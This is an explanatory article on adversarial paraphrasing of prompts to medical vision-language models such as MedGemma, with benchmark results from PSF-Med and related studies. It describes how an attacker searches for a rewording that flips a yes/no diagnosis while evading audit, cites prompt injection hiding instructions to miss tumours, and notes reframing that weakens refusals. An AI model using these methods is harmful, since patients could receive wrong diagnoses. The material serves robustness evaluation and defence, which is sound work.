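# Adversarial paraphrasing of prompts in medical vision-language models: attacks and defences

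## What medical vision-language models are and how rewording can attack them

A medical vision-language model (medical VLM) is an AI model that takes a medical image and text as input and answers in text. A doctor can give it a chest X-ray, type "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and get back "Yes" or "No". Some of these models change their answer when the doctor asks the same question in different words. An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial paraphrase, a rewording that keeps the question's meaning but makes the model answer wrongly. The attacker does not need to alter the image or the model.

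### From image and question to answer

MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, is a convenient example because Google has published its design and much of the research on rewording uses its 4-billion-parameter version, MedGemma-4B. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the model as an image encoder, SigLIP, joined to a language model, Gemma 3.

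The encoder converts the X-ray, resized to 896 by 896 pixels, into 256 image tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), a comparison of the two models on disease classification. A token is the unit that a language model processes. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a list of numbers that summarises part of the picture. The 256 tokens form a 16 by 16 grid, so each corresponds roughly to a square 56 pixels wide. The language model receives only these summaries, not the pixels. This matters for a finding like a small pneumothorax, which may appear only as a thin line near the edge of the lung.

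The tokens of the question follow the image tokens into the language model, which has 34 layers. In each layer, the model updates the numbers for one token using the numbers for others, so the words of the question and the content of the image mix from early on. Rewording the question changes these numbers even if the meaning stays the same. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

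For a yes/no question a researcher can stop at the first token of the answer and compare two probabilities. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, define the margin for an image x and a question q as

m(x, q) = log p("Yes" given x, q) − log p("No" given x, q).

A positive margin gives the answer "Yes" and a negative margin gives "No". The probability of "Yes", counting only those two options, is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 2.75 corresponds to 94% for "Yes" and a margin of 0.2 to about 55%. If a rewording lowers each margin by 0.5, the first answer stays "Yes" with slightly less confidence, while the second becomes "No". A change of answer between two wordings of the same question about the same image is called a flip, and it occurs when the margin changes sign.

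### The datasets

Medical visual question answering is the task of answering questions about medical images. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, a set of 3,515 questions that 15 clinical trainees wrote about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen. SLAKE, from 2021, has 642 images and about 14,000 questions in English and Chinese. Some of these questions require medical knowledge that the image does not contain.

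Two much larger collections contain chest X-rays and radiologists' reports but no questions, so researchers derive questions from the labels and reports. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from a Boston hospital. *PadChest* (2019) has more than 160,000 images from 67,000 patients at a hospital in Spain.

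Google trained MedGemma partly on MIMIC-CXR, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, but the model's list of training data does not include PadChest. Results on PadChest are therefore closer to what a hospital would get with its own scanners and patients.

### What counts as a paraphrase

VQA-RAD includes 733 questions that one trainee wrote by rewording another trainee's question. Some of these rewordings change the meaning. Lau and colleagues give the pair "Are there abnormal findings in the lower lung fields?" and "Are the lower lung fields normal?", which have opposite correct answers. They also pair "Is the heart seen in the image?" with a question about whether the heart is on the left. A model could answer the two questions in either pair differently and still be right.

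A stricter test is two-way entailment. One yes/no question entails another if every image that makes "yes" correct for the first also makes it correct for the second. In a strict paraphrase, each question entails the other, so both have the same correct answer for every possible image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) apply this test in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions asked in several wordings. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is a pneumothorax present?" pass it. The pair about the heart fails because an image with a heart on the left always shows a heart, but an image that shows a heart may show it on the right, where a few people have theirs.

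"Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?" are not paraphrases. On a clear image of a healthy chest, the correct answers are "no" and "yes" respectively, and on an image with an obvious pneumothorax they are reversed. Anyone who counted the questions as paraphrases would record a flip each time the model answered both correctly. The size of the resulting error varies with the model and the test set. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a retrained MedGemma changed its answer on 114 of 861 PadChest questions. The count fell only to 104 after the researchers removed rewordings that inverted the question or changed what it asked for.

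Synonyms can be harder to judge than negations. The examples in *PSF-Med* pair "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" and "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Atelectasis is a loss of air from the lung tissue itself, and a patient can have it without a pneumothorax. A doctor who types "collapsed lung" might mean either condition, so if a model changes its answer for that wording, this is weaker evidence of a fault than if it changes its answer for "Is a pneumothorax present?"

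Several other changes to the input can also turn an answer around, and studies do not always keep them apart from paraphrases.

| Change | Example | How it differs from a strict paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | "He was stabbed in the chest an hour ago. Is there a pneumothorax?" | It changes the apparent purpose, speaker or assumptions of the request |
| Typo or shorthand | "Is ther a pneumothorx?" or "PTX?" | The spelling changes, and the reader has to recover the meaning |
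| Prompt injection | Hidden text telling the model to report a healthy organ | It adds an instruction that the operator did not intend |
| Altered image | Changes to pixels that are too faint to notice | The question stays the same and the image changes |

Reframing needs its own category because a changed answer need not be a mistake. In the stabbing example, a radiologist who sees a doubtful line on the image could reasonably lean towards "yes" after hearing the history. Buskila (2026) found in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* that reframing can also weaken a medical model's refusals.

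Typos and shorthand are closer to paraphrase. *When Minor Edits Matter* (Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) uses another AI to write an attack on ultrasound models that includes both. The paper also lists underspecified and ambiguous requests among the variations that can shift a model's output, but a vague request may not have the same correct answer as a precise one.

Prompt injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid instructions in the text or images of 18 cancer cases to make models overlook the tumour. Attacks that alter the image itself have a longer history. *Prompt2Perturb* (2025), a medical example, makes imperceptible changes to breast ultrasound images. Defenders can look for an injected instruction or signs of tampering in an image file, but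 a strict paraphrase is an ordinary question and contains nothing foreign to look for.

### Who attacks, with what knowledge, and how often

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. For adversarial paraphrases, it must specify who words the prompt, what that person knows about the vision-language model and how many attempts they get.

A prompt's wording may come from a clinician, from a fixed template in the hospital's software, or from someone who alters the prompt before it reaches the model. Clusmann and colleagues describe several points where someone could interfere. Patient data can pass through outside clinics before it reaches the hospital's protected network, and may leave again for the company that runs the model. A malicious browser extension would be enough to change a prompt on the way. They name cybercriminals, blackmailers, insiders and political actors as possible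 attackers, though they ran their own attacks only in simulation.

An attacker who can alter the prompt could insert an instruction or replace the question outright, so the likely reason to paraphrase it instead is concealment. Someone who checks the records afterwards finds a sensible question and a wrong answer, which looks like an ordinary model error. The worst wording is worth studying even if nobody intends an attack, because in a hospital where thousands of people phrase their own questions, somebody will eventually type a bad wording by accident.

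Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the margin for any wording. A black-box attacker sees only the replies. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, have the public version of a model that a hospital has since retrained. White-box access is realistic for MedGemma because anyone can download it. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume a black-box attacker. They also count 58 that involve images or video and only 7 that leave visual input alone, which suggests that little of this research has dealt with wording.

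The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as what they know. An attacker with a copy of the model and of the X-ray can try wordings in private until one works and then send only that one. Someone who can alter only a single prompt, for an image they have never seen, has to choose a wording in advance without knowing whether it will work. A black-box attacker who searches on the live system leaves a trace with each attempt, and twenty near-identical questions about one X-ray are easier to notice than one. Such an attacker also needs to know the correct answer, or at least which answer would do harm.

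### The average wording and the worst one

Let P(q) be the set of strict paraphrases of a question q, including q itself, and let y be the correct answer for the image x. When users choose wordings from P(q) with certain frequencies, the error that matters to them is the average error, which is the share of those choices that produce an answer other than y. An attack depends on the maximum error, which is determined by whether any wording in P(q) produces a wrong answer. If a model answers correctly for 49 of 50 equally common wordings, its average error on that image is 2%, but an attacker who can find the remaining wording can make it fail every time.

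For yes/no questions the search has a compact form. Set s to +1 if the correct answer is "yes" and to −1 if it is "no". The attacker looks for

the q′ in P(q) with the smallest value of s · m(x, q′)

and succeeds as soon as that value falls below zero. This is a special case of the general formula in Jain and colleagues, in which an attacker maximises the model's error while keeping the change to the input within a limit. They distinguish an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong output, from a targeted one, which aims at a particular output. With a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so the two coincide. With four options to choose from, steering the model to one specific wrong diagnosis is a harder task than making it miss the right one.

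Attacks on text and images limit changes to the input differently. For an image, the limit is a number, such as the largest amount by which any pixel may differ from the original. A paraphrase must belong to P(q), and because no formula determines membership, a person or another model has to judge each candidate. A lenient judge accepts questions with a different meaning, which exaggerates the attack's success, while a strict one rejects valid rewordings and hides real failures. Wordings are also discrete. An attacker can change pixels in tiny steps in whichever direction increases the error, but there are no intermediate steps between "evidence of" and "signs of", so attacks on wording usually generate candidates and test them.

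No search covers every possible wording, so when an attack on a question fails, another wording might still succeed. If the paraphrases are valid, the measured success of an attack is therefore a lower limit on the model's vulnerability.

### Flip rates and attack success

Studies of rewording report two flip rates that are easy to confuse. The question-level flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. The pair-level flip rate is the share of original-paraphrase pairs in which the two answers differ. If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, the question-level rate for that question is 100% and the pair-level rate is 25%. The same model can have a question-level rate of 15% and a pair-level rate of 5% on the same test.

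Both rates are easy to measure because neither requires knowing the correct answer. But a flip can also change a wrong answer to a right one, and a model that says "No" to everything never flips, so neither rate measures accuracy.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the outcome that the attacker wants. Researchers define that outcome separately for each study, and their definition can change the rate considerably. Clusmann and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed 22% of the tumours without any attack and 89% with an injected instruction. They report the difference, 67%, as the success rate. If they had counted every missed tumour as a success, the rate would have been 89%. Researchers studying paraphrases must likewise decide whether to count questions that the model already gets wrong in their original wording.

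The number of paraphrases also affects the result. If each paraphrase has a 5% chance of flipping an answer and the flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip among k paraphrases is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 19% for four paraphrases and 64% for twenty. Under these assumptions, an attacker who tries enough paraphrases could flip almost any answer.

Real flips are not independent, because they cluster on questions where the margin is already close to zero and a small shift can change its sign. Consider a test in which 10% of the questions are borderline, with each paraphrase flipping the answer half the time, while the other 90% never flip. The average is still 5% per paraphrase, but four paraphrases now produce at least one flip on 9.4% of the questions, and twenty on just under 10%, because the attacker soon runs out of fragile questions. The exact numbers depend on how unevenly the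 fragility is spread, but for a given average, uneven fragility always lowers the chance of at least one flip.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found direct evidence that answers with small margins are more likely to flip. For each of the 861 PadChest questions, they measured the entropy of the answer, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest when "Yes" and "No" are equally likely and falls as the margin grows in either direction. Entropy separated the questions that flipped from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen flipped question has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The link is strong, but some answers flip even when the model is confident. "Borderline" here refers to the model's uncertainty, and a radiologist may find the same image easy.

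Flip rates also show this clustering, though more mildly than in the invented example. *PSF-Med* reports a pair-level flip rate of 4.8% for MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR. If flips were independent, that rate would affect about 14% of questions with three paraphrases, 18% with four and 22% with five. Sadanandan and Behzadan observed 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2%. The comparison is rough because the questions with five paraphrases are not the same as those with three. Even so, the observed rates are only a few points below those expected from independent flips, and they were still rising at five paraphrases. These figures don't show how far the rates would rise with twenty or a hundred.

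### Where the idea came from

Adversarial paraphrasing began in text-only research. In 2018 Mohit Iyyer, John Wieting, Kevin Gimpel and Luke Zettlemoyer published a neural network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure, and used its paraphrases to make language classifiers fail. Controlling the syntax let them produce many wordings of one sentence and test each.

Research on question answering followed in 2019, with more attention to making systems less sensitive to rewording. For questions about general photographs, Meet Shah and colleagues used cycle-consistency, in which the system answers a question, generates a new question from its answer, and learns to give the same answer to the new one. Wee Chung Gan and Hwee Tou Ng studied systems that answer questions about written passages and used a simpler method, paraphrase augmentation, which adds reworded questions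 to the training data. Research on medical models came later. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the usual tests on VQA-RAD and SLAKE measure how often a medical VLM is right, but not whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question.

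## PSF-Med: chest X-ray questions asked in several wordings

The PSF in PSF-Med stands for Paraphrase Sensitivity Failure. Sadanandan and Behzadan released the first version of the benchmark in February 2026 and a revised one in April, with more data, more models and a stricter check on the paraphrases. Their group at the University of New Haven, SAIL Lab (2026), also runs a leaderboard, last updated in August. The three sets of results differ widely, partly because the researchers did not always count flips in the same way.

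### How the benchmark was built

The revised benchmark has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases, or about 3.5 paraphrases per question. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection added in the revision. In the first version, half of the questions ask whether a finding is present. The others ask what is abnormal, where a finding is, how severe it is or which view the X-ray shows.

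GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the clinical meaning while changing the question's vocabulary, sentence structure, formality or scope. Changes of scope risk altering the meaning because they include adding words like "significant". If an image shows a trace of fluid around the lung, the correct answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?" is "yes", but the answer to "Is there a significant pleural effusion?" is arguably "no".

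Some candidates were therefore bound to be faulty, so the benchmark depends on how well the researchers filtered them out. In the first version, Sadanandan and Behzadan used software that scores how similar two questions are, plus a list of phrases such as "rule out" that can reverse a question's meaning. They chose the similarity cut-off after two annotators reviewed 100 pairs. For the revision, they had an AI judge check whether the two questions in each pair entailed each other. SAIL Lab identifies the judge as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku agreed with it on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs.

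The researchers show a model an image with the original question, then the same image with each paraphrase. The open models always pick the most probable next token, so their answers don't vary by chance. A program looks for words such as "present" or "absent" in each reply and discards any reply it cannot read as a yes or a no. In the first version, it discarded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies, depending on the model. Discarding these replies hides one kind of instability. A model that answers "Yes" to one wording and "cannot determine" to another is not counted as having flipped, though a doctor would notice the difference.

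### How often the models flip

The first version tested six models and found flip rates from 8% to 58%. The revision tested nine and found rates from 3% to 37%. The two ranges may not measure the same thing, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that the better filter removed many false flips. The first version reports rates per question. The revision also defines a per-question rate, but its main table is labelled as giving rates per paraphrase. If that label is right, the change of measure would have lowered the rates even if no model had changed its answers. In the first version, for example, MedGemma-4B's rate on MIMIC-CXR was 15.6% by question and 4.8% by pair.

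The unit is clearer on the leaderboard, where the rates are pair-level and cover only the 12,791 yes/no questions. The table lists them beside the question-level rates from February.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR, February (by question) | PadChest, February (by question) | MIMIC-CXR, August (by pair) | PadChest, August (by pair) | VinDr-CXR, August (by pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 8.1% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
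| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 9.3% | 26.8% | 7.4% | 17.8% | 0.8%* |
| MedGemma-4B | 15.6% | 42.4% | 8.3% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| CheXagent | 32.6% | 29.2% | – | – | – |
| CheXone | – | – | 8.2% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.9% | 58.2% | 15.6% | 0.8%* | 11.6% |
| RadFM | 55.1% | 58.0% | 13.7% | 32.8% | 54.7% |

\* The model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions.

The drop in MedGemma-4B's PadChest flip rate, from 42.4% to 13.4%, could be due entirely to the change from counting questions with at least one flip to counting individual pairs. The PadChest questions on the leaderboard have 4.3 paraphrases each on average, and if 13.4% of pairs flipped independently, about 46% of questions would have at least one flip.

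The switch to counting by pair cannot explain why MedGemma-27B's rate on PadChest rose from 9.9% to 13.9%, because it should have lowered the rate. Something else must have changed, such as the questions, the paraphrases or the way the program reads replies. LLaVA-Rad's results are stranger still, because it had the highest rate on PadChest in February but answered "yes" to nearly everything in August. MedGemma-27B has the lowest average in both sets of results and RadFM the highest, but the order of the models in between changes.

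Flip rates also vary across other papers by the same researchers. Before any retraining, MedGemma flipped on 13.6% of 250 PadChest questions in Sadanandan and Behzadan's paper on improving consistency, and on 74% of predictions in their study of entropy. The pair-level rate for PSF-Med is 0.16% in the consistency paper, about a thirtieth of the 4.8% in the benchmark paper. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the questions, paraphrases and counting method match.

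The revised comparison tested its two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on only the 500 hardest questions from each collection, so they cannot be ranked against the other models. In the August rerun of this harder test, GPT-5-mini flipped on 5.9% of pairs and Haiku on 11.1%. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because it also judged which pairs were equivalent, and any pair it wrongly judged to differ in meaning would have been excluded from the test.

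Some of GPT-5-mini's flips are also not caused by wording. The data file behind the leaderboard, also from SAIL Lab (2026), includes a control in which the model received the original question and image a second time. It changed its answer on 7.5% of the MIMIC-CXR questions, compared with a flip rate of 11.2% for paraphrases. On PadChest the two figures were 2.0% and 2.4%. Most of this model's apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The other commercial models have no such control.

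The models mostly fail on different questions. For each pair of models in the first version, Sadanandan and Behzadan calculated the correlation between the questions on which each model flipped. The average was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. An attacker who cannot test wordings on the target and has to practise on a different model would therefore learn little about which questions the target is likely to flip on. At least one pair, MedGemma-1.5-4B and RadFM, was an exception, with a correlation of 0.43.

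### Which rewordings cause flips

Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", caused flips in 6% to 8% of cases. Changing the sentence structure caused flips in 10% to 15%. The highest rates, 25% to 35%, came from changing how a question frames the presence or absence of a finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan call these rewordings "negation-adjacent", although their examples contain no negation. They change "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?"

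An attacker with few attempts would therefore do better to start by changing the question's framing, which works about four times as often as substituting a synonym. Framing also varies from one doctor to the next, and a doctor could easily type "any sign of" before a diagnosis without considering its effect.

The exact percentages are less certain than the order. For MedGemma-4B, the first version gives flip rates of 7.2% for synonyms, 12.1% for sentence structure, 18.7% for formality and 28.4% for framing. All four exceed the model's pair-level rate of 4.8% on MIMIC-CXR, but an average can't be lower than all of its parts unless a large category with very few flips is missing. The researchers probably calculated the two results on different selections of questions or in different units. Another breakdown in the paper gives 7.7% for synonyms, 8.3% for sentence structure and 39.4% for negation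 patterns. Framing has the highest rate in the first breakdown and negation in the second, but the gap between synonyms and sentence structure nearly disappears in the second.

### How many flips came from faulty paraphrases

The rewordings that cause the most flips are also the most likely to have reversed the question by accident. The revised paper's figures for one such type, negation, are hard to reconcile. It states that the AI judge rejected 93.3% of the negation paraphrases, but its final count still includes 16,714 of them. If those were the 6.7% that survived, GPT-4 would have had to write about 249,000 negation paraphrases, well over twice the size of the whole benchmark. A simpler explanation is that the researchers may have applied the first version's percentages to the new total without recounting. The first version gave negation a share of exactly 18%, and 18% of the new total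 of 92,856 is 16,714, to the nearest whole number. In that case the breakdown doesn't show how many negations passed the filter.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that faulty paraphrases explain only a minority of flips. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's entropy study, the retrained MedGemma's flip count on PadChest barely fell without the faulty rewordings. Flips also correlate only weakly between models. When a paraphrase reverses a question, every model that reads it properly should change its answer, so faulty pairs should make good models flip on the same questions, but they rarely do. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a model that overlooks the word "absent" will not flip on a reversed question, which would also lower the correlation.

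The two AI judges, however, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, disagreed on 5.6% to 8.4% of pairs, which is about as high as the flip rates of the steadiest models. MedGemma-27B, for example, flips on 6.4% of the MIMIC-CXR pairs. Nobody has shown that its flips fall mainly on the disputed pairs, but if they did, most of its apparent fragility on those images would be in doubt. Recalculating the rates without the disputed pairs would be an easy check, but the leaderboard does not include it.

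Doctors can judge better than either AI whether "lung collapse" and "atelectasis" mean the same thing on a ward. No clinicians adjudicated the pairs at scale for the paper. SAIL Lab has since added an audit in which clinicians reviewed 1,200 pairs, about 1.3% of the benchmark, to anchor the rules that the AI judge follows. The leaderboard doesn't give the share of pairs they accepted. That share would be useful because a random sample of 1,200 can estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.2 percentage points.

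### Blank and swapped images

Even with perfect paraphrases, a model can give the same answer to every wording by ignoring the X-ray and relying on the text alone. To test for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan took MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present and repeated them with a blank image and with the X-ray of another patient chosen at random.

| Result | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
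|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate with the real image | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's image | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |
| Flip rate with a blank image | 44.3% | 15.2% | 29.3% |
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 74.8% | 68.4% |

MedGemma-27B flips half as often as the 4B model, but it also keeps its answer more often without the image. The researchers conclude that some of its consistency may come from stable guesses based on the text. They describe this as a trade-off between consistency and visual grounding.

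The flip rates with a blank image support this reading. Without a real X-ray, MedGemma-4B's flip rate rises from 18.2% to 44.3%, so the image must normally keep many of its answers consistent across wordings. MedGemma-27B's flip rate rises much less and stays fairly low, while CheXagent's barely changes.

Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off, however, and CheXagent does not fit one, because it flips more than MedGemma-4B and also seems to depend less on the image. The comparison between the two MedGemma models is also uncertain. The revised paper repeats these figures from the first version, but its new main table shows the 4B model flipping less than the 27B model on MIMIC-CXR. In the August results, the 27B model again flips less on those images, but by less than two percentage points.

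Both tests can also make a model that uses the image appear to ignore it. For example, a perfect model might be asked 100 questions, 80 of them about findings that are absent. Shown a blank image instead, it sensibly answers "no" every time. Its answers to those 80 questions don't change, even though it used the X-ray to answer them the first time. The 85.0% for MedGemma-27B might therefore partly reflect how often "no" is the right answer. The paper also describes the blank image as grey in one place and white in another, and a model's default answer could depend on the colour.

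Random swaps have a similar problem, since two patients often have the same correct answer. A perfect model should change its answer on 32% of swaps if a finding is present in 20% of patients, and on 18% if it is present in 10%. MedGemma-4B's 30.8% and MedGemma-27B's 19.6% could therefore each be the ideal rate for some mix of patients. SAIL Lab found that 242 of the swaps in GPT-5-mini's swap test on 500 PadChest questions left the correct answer unchanged. The model kept its answer on 85.4% of all swaps, but on only 72.9% of those that changed the correct answer.

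A further experiment measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the words. It used 200 PadChest images on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. The tenth of the image with the highest attention covered 14.2% of the box in cases without a flip and 8.4% in cases with one. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this as a sign that flips are associated with poor grounding. But a randomly chosen tenth of the image would cover about 10% of the box, so neither result is far from chance. The researchers also acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

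### Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite answer

Controlling the correct answer repairs the swap test. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using eight openly available AI systems and 2,548 yes/no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. For questions about whether a finding is present, they replaced the X-ray once with another patient's X-ray that has the same correct answer and once with an X-ray that has the opposite answer. They then counted how many of a system's originally correct answers changed.

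An ideal system would change none of its answers in the same-answer swap and all of them in the opposite-answer swap. Subtracting the percentage of answers changed in the first swap from the percentage changed in the second gives a score of 100 for that system and 0 for one that ignores the image. Unlike agreement with a blank image, this score does not rise or fall with a model's default answer. As a fraction, it equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, where sensitivity is the share of present findings that the system reports as present and specificity is the share of absent findings that it reports as absent.

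MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 23.9% of its correct answers in the same-answer swap and 53.5% in the opposite-answer swap, for a score of 29.6. It used the image, but kept nearly half of its correct answers when the swap made them wrong. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, two general-purpose models, behaved similarly. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% and 15.0%, so its answers depended slightly on the image but hardly on the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question and scored 0.

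Lotfinia and colleagues also confirmed the problem with blank images. When they showed the models random noise or a photograph of a cat, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the two general-purpose models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. How often these answers matched the models' earlier ones therefore depended on how many of the earlier answers had been "no", which has little to do with how the models read a real X-ray.

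Accuracy was a poor substitute for such tests. A text-only version of MedGemma-27B was right on 55.3% of the questions it answered, which was higher than the scores of two systems that receive the image. It reached 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it answers "yes" to nearly every question about a finding. But on questions whose answer depends on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 53.0%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, and Gemma-4-26B, the best of the models that take both image and text, scored 63.4%.

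### Why a low flip rate does not show safety

If a model's answer to a yes/no question flips between strict paraphrases, at least one answer must be wrong. If the two answers differ in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of all answers are wrong. The flip rate therefore sets a lower limit on the model's errors but no upper limit.

On the leaderboard's set of the 500 hardest VinDr-CXR questions, where the correct answer is always "yes", GPT-5-mini had a flip rate of only 5.1%, one of the lowest in the comparison. According to SAIL Lab, it answered "yes" to 4.2% of the original questions, so it missed about 96% of the findings. It answered "yes" more often without any image (22.6%). These questions are unusually hard, and the model did far better on PadChest, but anyone who had chosen a model by its flip rate on the VinDr-CXR questions could have picked one that almost never reported disease on them.

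LLaVA-Rad on PadChest and MedGemma-1.5-4B on VinDr-CXR had the two lowest rates in the August table, both 0.8%, because they said "yes" to almost everything. SAIL Lab therefore leaves both results out of the models' averages. MedGemma also learned to say "yes" every time when Sadanandan and Behzadan trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases.

Selecting for consistency may also favour the wrong models in a less obvious way. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, and checked which correct answers changed. Before the area was covered, MedGemma-1.5-4B's average confidence was 95.0% for the answers that changed and 99.7% for those that didn't. The gap was wider for Qwen3-VL-32B, at 82.3% against 93.5%. Less confident answers flip more easily, so rewording could be most likely to change the answers that depend on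 the visible evidence. Nobody has tested this directly, and some findings leave signs outside the marked area, so an unchanged answer may still come from the image.

A low flip rate is informative when the same model also changes its answer for an X-ray with the opposite finding. Both tests are needed because LLaVA-Med-7B would pass a consistency test on these questions by always answering "yes", while a model that follows the image could still change its answer when a doctor adds "any sign of" to the question. Comparisons with doctors also depend on whether the test includes cases without the finding. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another set of 80 cases, where every finding was present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% and beat all three radiologists.

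## Rewording tests in pathology, mammography and frontier models

PSF-Med covers only chest X-rays and mostly open models, so its flip rates may not hold for other images or for the strongest commercial systems. Studies from April to November 2026 test rewording on tissue slides, mammograms, brain scans and newer models. It changes answers in all of these areas, often with little effect on accuracy. The strongest models change their answers less often, but a false report in the prompt can still turn most of their correct answers into wrong ones.

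### Tissue slides

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on multiple-choice questions about scanned slides of tumour tissue. SlideChat is built for whole slides, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 are general-purpose models that accept images, and the fourth system, a text-only version of Qwen3, never received the slides. The researchers asked each question in its original form and in several paraphrases, keeping the slide, the options and the correct answer fixed.

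Paraphrasing changed the answer on 8% to 23% of questions, depending on the system, but the researchers detected no change in accuracy for any of the four. The share reached 25% when they also varied the sentence that introduces the question or added a line giving the model a persona. Even SlideChat, the steadiest system, changed a quarter of its answers when only the introductory sentence varied.

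SlideChat also hardly uses the slide, so whether its answers change or stay the same when a question is reworded has little to do with the tissue. In a separate test of 1,227 questions, it answered 74.8% correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built from scored only 43.5% without the slide, close to the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. About 31 percentage points of SlideChat's accuracy therefore come from patterns it learned from its training questions.

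*PathLang* (2026) tested pathology models that choose a diagnosis by comparing the slide with written descriptions of each disease. Rewording the descriptions made accuracy vary widely for many of the models, but KEEP's accuracy was fairly stable.

### Mammograms

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to classify mammograms on two standard scales. Breast density has four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. BI-RADS, which radiologists use to report what a mammogram shows and what should happen next, runs from 0 to 6. The researchers reworded the questions by replacing specialist terms with general ones, such as "mammogram" with "image". The mammogram itself did not change, so the correct answer stayed the same.

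On a large screening collection, rewording changed 5% to 22% of the BI-RADS answers and 3% to 38% of the density answers. The net effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. On a second collection, rewording changed 5% to 20% of the BI-RADS answers.

Most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which can happen when a question has more than two options. The models were also less accurate than always choosing the most common BI-RADS category, which would have been right 59.4% of the time. The best model, MedGemma-4B, was right 42.4% of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence of how rewording would affect a mammography system good enough to use. Nam and colleagues could not test the specialised mammography systems because the developers have not released them.

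### How accuracy can stay level while answers change

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about 100 patients, first in wording A and then in wording B.

| | Right with wording B | Wrong with wording B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with wording A** | 60 patients | 10 patients |
| **Wrong with wording A** | 10 patients | 20 patients |

The model is right for 70 of the 100 patients with each wording, so comparing the two accuracies shows no difference. But for 20 patients, the answer is right with one wording and wrong with the other. An attacker who knows which wording is worse for each patient can lower the accuracy to 60%, because only 60 patients get the right answer with both wordings.

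This happened with InternVL3-8B's density answers. Rewording turned 675 right answers into wrong ones and 731 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.4%. Those figures imply roughly 4,300 questions, which means the model lost more than a third of its correct answers and was right under both wordings only about 28% of the time.

Rewording the prompt corrects some women's results and makes others wrong, and these changes cancel out in the average. US rules require clinics to notify patients about their breast density. If a clinic relied on this model, a woman with dense breasts could be told the wrong category because someone typed "image" instead of "mammogram".

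### Changing the order of the options

The largest changes in accuracy come from altering a prompt's format, not its wording. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 100 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia. The model was right on 56% when option A was "Pneumonia" and option B was "No Pneumonia", and on 75% with the options reversed.

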